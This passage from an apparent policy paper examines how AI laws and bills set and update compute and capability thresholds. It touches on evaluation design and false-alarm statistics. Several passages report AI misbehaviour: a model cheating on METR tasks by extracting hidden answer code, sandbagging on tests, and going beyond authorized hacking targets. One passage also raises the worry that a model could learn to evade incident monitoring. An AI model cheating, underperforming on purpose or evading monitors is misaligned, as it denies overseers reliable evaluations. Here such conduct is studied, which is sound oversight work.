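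California's lawmakers have twice considered letting state officials change the threshold, and dropped the idea the second time. The first bill, SB 1047 in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions before training them. It set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and required the state's Government Operations Agency to update that figure by regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not change a separate condition that training had cost more than $100 million, so it could not have extended the bill to models that cost less to train, however capable they became.

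When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The law he signed a year later provides a weaker way to do so than SB 1047 did.

In an earlier draft of SB 53, which the committee considered in July 2025, 10^26 FLOP was only a provisional definition of a "large developer". From 1 January 2027 the state's Attorney General could replace it by regulation and revise it every year, and the old definition would stay in force until he did. The regulations had to reflect technological developments and scientific literature, and apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to report promptly to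 the legislature with a proposal and could not add them to the definition himself.

An official could adjust the definition within the group that lawmakers had in mind, but extending it to a new group required a new law. The duty to report was also an adaptation trigger, because a specified finding started a procedure for changing the law. Its weakness was that nobody could force the Attorney General to make the finding.

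The final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), removes this power. By 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, the Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It sends its recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to debate them, vote on them or reply. Ordinary California statutes take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a recommendation delivered at the start of 2027 usually won't change the definitions before 2028. At the slow estimate from *The Closing Window*, the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds over that year.

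The law requires the department to consider whether a developer can tell before training that a definition will apply to it, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour definitions based on compute, which a developer plans in advance, over those based on test results, which it learns only after training. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as this is consistent with the law's purposes.

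Its main instruction, however, is to keep "frontier model" defined as a model at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" as a well-resourced one. A cheap model that matches the best models of a year ago fits neither description, even if it is dangerous. The legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation might then be needed. It dropped the July draft's requirement that an official promptly report such a risk.

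In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still treat which companies SB 53 should cover as one of the main choices California faces in implementing the law. They expect these early choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, use the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Mondaq's guide to the three laws covers their requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, annual audits from 2028, but describes no procedure for updating the threshold. Changing it by statute in all three states would require a vote in each legislature. Each state also has a reason to wait for the others, because lowering its threshold alone would end a common standard that companies and regulators both find convenient. Developers have started to treat the laws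 as one standard. OpenAI, for example, designed its Frontier Governance Framework to match all three.

Thresholds also need updating in laws that mainly require disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should begin with compulsory disclosure, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good argument about the content of the duties, since a requirement to publish a safety framework doesn't become obsolete when models improve. But these laws use a number to specify who must disclose, and that number does become obsolete.

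### A classified federal threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains no compute threshold. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments sixty days to develop a classified process for testing AI models' performance in cyber operations, and to determine how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials.

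Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it sets up substantial procedures, including the pre-release window.

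Testing capability directly avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. If a small model were very good at hacking, the NSA could cover it no matter how it was trained. The director can also raise or lower the capability threshold at any time, without a vote or public consultation. But a model that is good at designing pathogens and poor at hacking would fall outside the process, because the order covers only cyber capabilities.

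Critics object to the secrecy. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the new process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI while many of its details remained confidential. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them and hostile states could learn what American agencies consider dangerous. But secrecy about the tests also hides the threshold and any change to it. If the director raised the threshold just before a favoured company released a model, outsiders could not tell. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" but does not require them to publish anything, and it creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

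The scheme is voluntary, which limits the damage in principle, because a developer that dislikes the process can decline to take part. But it may hesitate to decline, since the same government used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the order. Covered status also affects who gets a powerful model first, because officials help select the early users. The government could disclose how many models it has covered, when the threshold last changed and in which direction, without revealing any test questions.

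### A threshold that can only rise

The most detailed American clause is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would set federal rules for frontier developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by 9 September.

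The bill defines a frontier model by the familiar threshold of 10^26 FLOP and sorts developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The spending test can cover a company with rich investors but few customers, which California's $500 million revenue test would miss. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors, and very large ones would also need continuous assessment by a licensed independent verification organization.

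Section 3(f) lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, increase any of these thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best suited to covering the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excluding those that do not. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and the basis for it. The public can comment on a proposed increase, which takes effect no earlier than 180 days after the final version is published.

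Much of this is better than the European clause. The bill sets a timetable, states a purpose and requires the Under Secretary to give reasons even when nothing changes. But the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, which conflicts with the purpose. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which make models below the threshold more dangerous. If the evidence showed that the right level was 10^25 FLOP, the Under Secretary could not lower it from 10^26. At the slow estimate of efficiency gains, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold between reviews.

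An upward-only power is reasonable for the dollar amounts, because inflation gradually reduces their real value. It is also defensible for compute. Lowering the compute threshold would expose new companies to penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and many legislators think that only Congress should extend such duties. A developer just below the threshold would also know that no official could bring it within the law, and in Montagnes and Wolton's model that kind of certainty attracts investment. But the clause makes it easiest to change the threshold in the direction that regulated companies will lobby for. The FRONTIER Act thus reverses the best arrangement in the previous section's worked example, which put a burden on raising the threshold and left the decision-maker free to lower it.

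Raising the compute threshold would reduce paperwork, but it would also exempt any model that no longer counted as a frontier model from the bill's emergency orders. States might not be able to regulate those models instead. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and it targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's Department of Technology could keep recommending a lower threshold every January, but the legislature probably could not adopt it.

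### Triggers, powers and reviews

Some of these clauses are not adaptation triggers, because they don't require anyone to act on a finding. A clause that only lets an official act is a power, and one that only requires an official to look into the matter is a duty to review. The table applies this distinction to each text.

| Text | Who can change what | Required finding | Direction | Timing | Outside check | Type of clause |
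|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | Commission: compute threshold, benchmarks | Change is "necessary" to reflect the state of the art | Both | No deadline to act, then 3 to 6 months for objections | Veto by Parliament or Council | Vague trigger |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Commission: status of one model | Capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact models | Adds a model, or removes it on reassessment | No deadline; provider can request reassessment after 6 months | Scientific panel can send an alert | Power |
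| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency: compute thresholds | Update should reflect technology and risk | Both | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | Approval by the Board of Frontier Models | Trigger set off by a date |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General: definition of large developer | Definition should reflect technology and fit the frontier | Both, but no extension to small or lagging developers | From 1 January 2027, revised yearly | New law needed for any extension | Power, with a trigger for a report |
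| SB 53, as enacted | Legislature: three definitions | None | Both | Recommendations by 1 January 2027, then yearly | Ordinary legislative process | Duty to review |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Legislature: compute threshold | None | Both | No timetable in Mondaq's guide | Ordinary legislative process | No updating clause in Mondaq's guide |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director: capability threshold | Classified cyber tests | Both | Process due within 60 days, changes at any time | None outside the government | Power |
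| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary: compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Level best suited to covering catastrophic risk | Up only | Review every 2 years, then at least 180 days' delay | Public comment and published reasons | Power and duty to review |

Among laws now in force, only Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires a threshold to be changed when a condition is met. That condition is so vague that the Commission has been able to treat the duty as a discretionary power. SB 1047 had a clearer trigger, an annual deadline of 1 January. But the deadline was unrelated to how capable models are, and the agency might have met it by reissuing the same number every year.

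The differences would matter if, for example, researchers found that a freely available model trained on 3 × 10^24 FLOP could break into power stations. In Europe, the scientific panel could alert the Commission, which could designate the model without changing the threshold. The NSA director could treat it as a covered model, but the developer could refuse to cooperate. In California, the Department of Technology could mention it in its next annual report. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could not change the threshold. Even in Europe, which has the best tools, there would be no legal deadline for a decision.

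Legislators write firmer triggers for less contested matters. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. If that stops being true, the office "shall revoke" the arrangement. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary's rules to list findings that require a verification organization's licence to be withdrawn, and one of them is that technological change has made its methods obsolete. The bill doesn't require an obsolete compute threshold to be changed, but similar wording would work there. The Under Secretary could be required to propose a lower threshold if models below the current one were found to present catastrophic risk, though Congress would first have to allow the threshold to be lowered.

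## Choosing what the trigger measures and where to set it

A provision that requires an official to act on a finding needs a measure to base the finding on, which can differ from the measure used in the threshold. For example, California could keep using training compute to determine which developers must publish a safety framework, and use hacking tests to determine when the compute threshold should change. The threshold should use something developers can plan, because they have to know before training whether it will cover their model. Since the trigger has to detect changes that nobody planned, it can use tests that are run after a model has been trained.

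### Training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the founding analysis of compute thresholds, argues that training compute is easy to calculate and that a developer can estimate it before training begins. A cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model's design or data. Using more compute also costs more, so small firms mostly stay below the threshold. A developer that cuts compute to avoid regulation usually ends up with a weaker model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise finds that laws use compute mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

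Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve only as an initial filter, because it tracks risk indirectly. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts its data, which correlates with its capabilities, which correlate with risk, and each of these correlations is loose. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needed. They thought that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties.

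Heim and Koessler saw a drawback to each of the usual reasons for moving a compute threshold. Lowering it to keep up with better algorithms also burdens more small developers. Raising it because hardware is cheaper reduces paperwork but allows more risk, since cheaper hardware doesn't change what a model trained on 10^25 FLOP can do. They thought officials applying the American executive order then in force should consider whether to move the threshold at least every couple of months, far more often than California's annual review or the FRONTIER Act's review every two years.

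Part of their analysis is now out of date. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and advised counting only pre-training, the first and largest phase, because fine-tuning added little. In January 2025, a month after releasing its V3 model, DeepSeek released R1, which showed that later training could produce strong reasoning (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*).

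In 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A trigger based on the growth of training compute would have missed this change. Compute is still useful for deciding which models to test first, but it is now a poor way to detect unexpected gains in capability.

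### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation measures something closer to what lawmakers care about and works for models of any size. But Heim and Koessler pointed out that slight changes to a prompt can change the result, and that failing to find a capability does not prove the model lacks it. The result also comes late, because nobody can test a model before training begins. A developer that wants a low score can choose tests that suit that aim or train the model to do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging.

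Two disputes in 2026 showed how much a score also depends on the test procedure. The first concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and goal without instructions. A model plays through a *harness*, software that passes it each new game state and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributed much of the model's difficulty to the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record became too long. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised the model's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

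ARC Prize, the benchmark's publisher, then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter, which preserves its reasoning between moves. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapter. On the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on that setting, and "none" scored higher than "low". If a law had set a trigger at 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the developer and the regulator could each have cited an official score in their favour.

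Both harnesses have a legitimate use. The Standard one compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed the 99.9 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared this with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness. A company launching a product prefers the higher score, but one facing new duties above 80 percent would prefer the lower. A trigger meant to detect danger should use the strongest setup a determined user could build, since attackers will do the same. To rank models or follow a trend, the regulator needs to use one harness for all of them.

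The second dispute was about cheating. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, counted in the time a human needs for the same task. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts:

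| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is a reasonable expert judgment, but a clause with a fixed number leaves no room for it. The usual rule would also be awkward in law, because it lowers a model's score for cheating and so could keep a capable model below the trigger. Breaking into a test's hidden files is itself a skill that a trigger for hacking ability should detect.

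A clause that relies on an evaluation therefore has to specify the test version, the harness, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts and how cheating is handled. These details belong in a technical annex that the regulator can amend, but changes should apply only to later tests, so that a decision-maker can't choose the procedure after seeing the result. The clause also has to name who runs the test, since an evaluator that depends on the developer for access or fees has a reason to be lenient.

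### The rate of change of an index

A trigger can respond to how fast an index that combines many test results rises. Bank regulators do something similar when they set capital buffers by how far lending has grown above its trend. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this type. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes it, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research, rather than more compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

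METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of a public index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 lies inside that interval, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. That week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

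A rate of change can reveal an acceleration whose cause nobody foresaw, but measuring it takes months of data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July, almost four months earlier, had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic's estimate six weeks earlier had been at least 1.5, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. A regulator looking only at public models could have missed it.

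Developers therefore control much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster. A law could partly solve this by giving the regulator confidential access to the evidence, but the developer could still influence the index by delaying its tests or replacing some benchmarks. And if progress stayed fast but steady, a trigger based on acceleration would never operate, however dangerous the models became.

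### Incidents

A serious incident is strong evidence of danger, but it comes only after harm or a near miss. The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard developers look for them. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of Sol with uncovering misbehaviour, and found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared the incidents. It added that a future model with far fewer such incidents could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. A trigger based on the number of reports would therefore favour developers that don't look for incidents over those that do.

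A better trigger is a single incident of specified severity, which victims and outside researchers can report as well as the developer. A developer could still try to classify a serious incident as a minor one. Incidents are most useful for revealing dangers that existing tests don't cover. After a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorized targets when given a difficult or impossible task. It reported that Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and that Astra never did.

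### Relative rules

Lawmakers can also use a relative threshold instead of a fixed number. Heim and Koessler describe a dynamic threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used for the largest model. Another version would cover the ten most capable models. The AI Act's fixed number is already based on a relative standard, because the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Relative thresholds update automatically, and limiting the number of models covered keeps the regulator's workload steady.

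Their main weakness is that they exempt increasingly capable models as the frontier advances. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, a model just below the one-tenth threshold will have effectively about 14 times as much compute as a model just below it a year earlier. If a capability becomes dangerous at some fixed level, exempt models will eventually reach it. Prabhakar and colleagues report that, by mid-2026, independent assessments put leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. Such systems could rank outside the top ten and still match models the law covered months earlier.

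A developer could also fill several of the ten places with near-copies of one model, so the law would have to count developers or model families. Developers can't know their rank before training, because it depends on what competitors release. Rank can also depend on disputed testing choices, such as how to score cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that Sol's time horizon of 11.3 hours put it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but that counting its cheating as success would multiply that figure more than twentyfold. Relative rules are best kept for duties that use scarce public staff, such as testing by a government institute.

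The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | What it catches | When the result arrives | Who produces it | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large training runs | Before training, as an estimate | Developer, with checks by cloud providers | Rely on later training or longer reasoning |
| Capability evaluation | Dangerous skills in models of any size | During or after training | Developer, contractor or government institute | Sandbag, or choose a favourable procedure |
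| Rate of change of an index | Acceleration, whatever its cause | After months of data | Index publisher, or developer for unreleased models | Withhold models or change the benchmarks |
| Incidents | Dangers that no test covers | After harm or a near miss | Developers, victims and researchers | Monitor less, or classify incidents as minor |
| Relative rank | The leading models of the moment | After each major release | Whoever ranks the models | Release near-copies |

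A law can combine these measures. Compute could determine which models a regulator routinely tests, and capability evaluations could set off the trigger. A severe incident could also set it off, without any evaluation score. The regulator would also need the power to test smaller models that it had reason to suspect. If the index accelerated, the regulator would have a reason to test more often.

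### Changes after release

An evaluation describes a model as it was on the day of the test. The provider may later fine-tune the model, replace its safety filters or rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives). *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one that had been evaluated. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while it changed the underlying model across ten documented releases.

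Rules on changes to released models often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial", without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall would replace these words with three triggers:

- A *capability trigger* applies when a change moves benchmark results by more than a set amount, significantly alters how often the model refuses dangerous requests, or introduces a new dangerous capability. The provider then has to repeat the full evaluation.
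- A *drift trigger* applies when the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. The provider then has to update its documentation.
- A *component trigger* applies when the provider changes a part of the system around the model, such as a filter, the system prompt or access to tools. The provider then has to disclose the change within a fixed period.

The proposal follows Heim and Koessler's principle of attaching light duties to crude measures. Noticing that a filter has changed requires no test, and the only consequence is a notice. The numerical thresholds still have to be set, since the paper's numbers are only illustrations. Abraham and Bucknall also expect providers to optimize for the fixed prompts while their models drift in other ways. Rotating the prompts or keeping them secret would reduce this problem but not prevent it.

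Outsiders would also need permission to test. Six of the nine companies ban benchmarking in their contract terms or restrict competing uses so broadly that they discourage it, so Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing. Matching a model to its evaluation is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies every version by a fingerprint calculated from its contents, and a regulator could require the same whenever the duties that apply to a model depend on a test score.

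### When a test stops being useful

OpenAI claims that Astra scores so close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, the FrontierMath Tier 4 mathematics problems (98 percent) and ExploitBench (100 percent) that these tests can hardly register further improvement. METR's tasks also became too easy to give reliable results for the best models. In November 2026 METR published a new version, which *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

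A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a given level, but it can no longer rank the leading models or measure how fast they are improving. If a clause sets a second, higher level, there may be no test to measure it. Indices also change. The one on which DeepSeek's V4-Flash scored 47 had reached version 5.0.1 by late November, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A score of 47 on one version may not be equivalent to 47 on another.

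The clause should therefore name a successor test or a way to choose one. It could give the regulator ninety days to adopt a replacement once any model scores above 90 percent, and require it to run both tests on the same models to find the new score that matches the old trigger level. The clause also needs a default in case the regulator misses the deadline. It could keep existing duties in force and have an independent panel choose the test. This would be safer than letting duties lapse, which would give developers a reason to obstruct the new test, or making them stricter automatically, which would give a regulator that wanted stricter duties a reason to delay.

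### False alarms and delay

Even a well-specified test gives uncertain results. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is 4.7 times the bottom, a gap equal to about nine months of progress if time horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart indicated.

Suppose a regulator takes one reading a month and that, while capability is still below the trigger level, 5 percent of readings wrongly put it above. The chance of a year without a false alarm is 0.95^12, or 54 percent, so the chance of at least one is 46 percent. The regulator can reduce this by requiring two high readings in a row. The chance that both readings in a given pair of consecutive months are wrong is 0.05², or 0.25 percent. A year has eleven such pairs, and after allowing for overlaps, the chance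 of a false alarm over the year is about 2.6 percent.

That figure assumes the errors are independent, which they often are not. A faulty harness in March will probably still be faulty in April. If a wrong reading has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, the annual chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 percent.

Waiting the extra month also gives capability time to grow, by about 19 percent (a factor of 2^(1/4)) if it doubles every four months. The wait can also be longer than a month, since tests sometimes miss a capability that is there. If each reading has an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the first detection takes 1.25 readings on average, but getting two in a row takes 2.8. The regulator could instead have two teams run different tests in the same month and act if both readings are high. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 3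 percent per year, and no extra month is needed. Running a second test need not be expensive, since ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each.

The procedure after a trigger is met usually takes much longer than the test. If the European Commission spent six months preparing a delegated act, and Parliament and the Council took the full three months they have to object, capability that doubles every four months would meanwhile grow by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. The trigger therefore has to be set well below the level that lawmakers consider dangerous. If that level were a time horizon of 100 hours, the trigger would be 21 hours for a nine-month procedure, or 18 if a second reading added a month. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's new chart. At that rate, the trigger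 for the ten-month procedure would be about 15 hours. METR's first two figures for Sol were 11.3 hours, which is below all three trigger levels, and 71 hours, which is above them.

A trigger set so early may prove unnecessary if benchmarks exaggerate what models can do at work, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026, when the length of real tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. METR's new tasks give him some support, since its staff did not consider any of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR found a clear acceleration. This disagreement is a good reason for the first response to a trigger to impose little burden and be easy to reverse.

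### Separate levels for switching on and off

When capability is close to the trigger level, chance puts some readings above it and others below. If the true value were exactly at that level, each reading would be like a coin toss, and a duty that followed the readings would switch on or off five or six times a year, too often for any developer to plan for.

The solution is to use two levels, as a thermostat does. The duty begins when a reading exceeds the upper level and ends only when a reading drops below the lower level. If the lower level is two standard errors below the upper one and the true value stays at the upper level, about one in 44 monthly readings (2.3 percent) will end the duty by mistake. A wider gap, however, can keep a duty in force longer after the reason for it has gone.

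Separate levels for starting and ending a duty are most useful when the measure can fall, as the rate of progress or the number of incidents can. A duty to report more often could begin when an index grows at twice its earlier rate and end when growth stays below 1.5 times the earlier rate for two quarters. The capabilities of a released model rarely decline, so a duty based on them would usually end for another reason, for example because hospitals and banks had fixed the weaknesses that the model could exploit.

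### The cost of each mistake

How much evidence a trigger should require depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability that capability has really crossed the level, F the harm from acting on a false alarm, and M the harm from failing to act on a real one. Acting does less harm on average if pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently if M/F > (1 − p)/p.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that capability is above the trigger level at the time of a reading, and the test, as before, detects 80 percent of real crossings and gives false alarms in 5 percent of readings below the level. After one alarm, the probability of a real crossing is (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 25 percent. Acting then makes sense only if a missed crossing would do at least about three times as much harm as a false alarm. If a second reading with independent errors also gives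 an alarm, the probability rises to about 84 percent, and acting makes sense even if a false alarm would do five times as much harm as a missed crossing.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response. Requiring a developer to share its test results for a month does little harm, so one alarm is enough to justify it. Suspending a model that hospitals rely on is far more disruptive and usually needs a second test. But if a developer is about to publish a dangerous model for anyone to download, the harm from a missed alarm may be irreversible, because the regulator can't recall the copies. It could therefore reasonably delay the release after one alarm while it runs the second test.

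A trigger that loosens a rule does more harm by firing wrongly than by firing late. Raising a compute threshold by mistake may exempt dangerous models, while leaving it too low for another few months mainly means extra paperwork for developers. A law could therefore tighten duties after two high readings but loosen them only after a full year of reassuring ones and under a procedure fixed in advance.

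## Automatic responses and fast procedures

A trigger must lead to some response once it is met. The threshold or duty can change automatically, as tax brackets do in countries that tie them to inflation. The law can instead require an official to act or explain publicly why no action is needed. A third option is to start a shortened procedure that produces a decision in weeks or months, where the ordinary one takes years.

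An automatic change is the fastest kind and leaves the least room for favouritism, but it depends on a reliable measure to trigger it. Tax brackets can follow a price index because a statistical office with no stake in the result publishes the index regularly, and a small error in it does little harm. AI has no comparable measure yet, as GPT-6 Astra's two official scores on the same puzzle test showed. Leaving the decision to an official allows a misleading reading to be corrected, but the official can also ignore an accurate one. A shortened procedure keeps human judgment but drops some of the checks on it, such as public comment, so officials may be tempted to use the procedure when nothing is urgent.

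### A formula that officials may overrule

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators agreed on international rules called Basel III. One of them, the countercyclical capital buffer, requires banks to hold extra capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) when lending has grown too fast. The buffer ranges from zero to 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

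The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how to calculate a suggested buffer from the credit-to-GDP gap. A country's authority finds the gap by dividing all lending to households and businesses by GDP and subtracting the ratio's long-term trend. The suggested buffer is zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5 percent if the gap is 10 points or more. Between these limits, the buffer rises linearly with the gap, so a gap of 6 points gives 1.25 percent.

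The Committee compared several measures and chose this one because it performed best. Property and share prices tended to fall back towards their trend well before banks got into trouble, so a formula based on them would have released the buffer too early. Low loan losses were no better as a guide, because they occur in both ordinary good years and dangerous booms.

Even the best measure can mislead. Suppose lending is 150 percent of GDP, exactly on trend, and GDP then falls by 5 percent while lending stays the same. The ratio rises to about 158 percent, nearly 8 points above trend, so the suggested buffer goes from zero to about 1.8 percent. An automatic rule would make banks hold more capital in the middle of a recession, when the buffer is meant to keep them lending.

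National authorities must therefore calculate and publish the figure but don't have to follow it. They should review the evidence at least quarterly, comment publicly at least once a year and explain any change. The ECB (2019) calls this "guided discretion".

The Bank of England used that discretion when it raised the British buffer to 1 percent from November 2018, although the credit gap was well below zero and the formula gave a buffer of zero. When the pandemic began in March 2020, it cut the buffer to zero immediately, which freed capital that banks would never have had to build up under the formula. The US Federal Reserve voted to keep its buffer at zero in the years before the pandemic, so it had nothing to release. Britain's experience is one favourable case, and a less careful authority could have used the same freedom to leave the buffer at zero during a boom.

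Researchers disagree about how much weight the formula deserves. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, used a sample of EU countries to argue that the credit gap isn't always the best guide to the capital banks need to cover their loan losses. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms but defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. Both positions are compatible with using the gap as a reference point that officials can overrule.

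A published reference figure makes it easier to see when a regulator has failed to act. A banking authority that leaves its buffer at zero when the formula suggests 2 percent has to defend the difference, and critics can ask about it. The Commission has no such figure under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act. The AI Office could publish one every quarter, using a fixed method to calculate the compute threshold that would separate the most capable models from the rest. The Commission could still reject the result.

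### Mandatory action for failing banks

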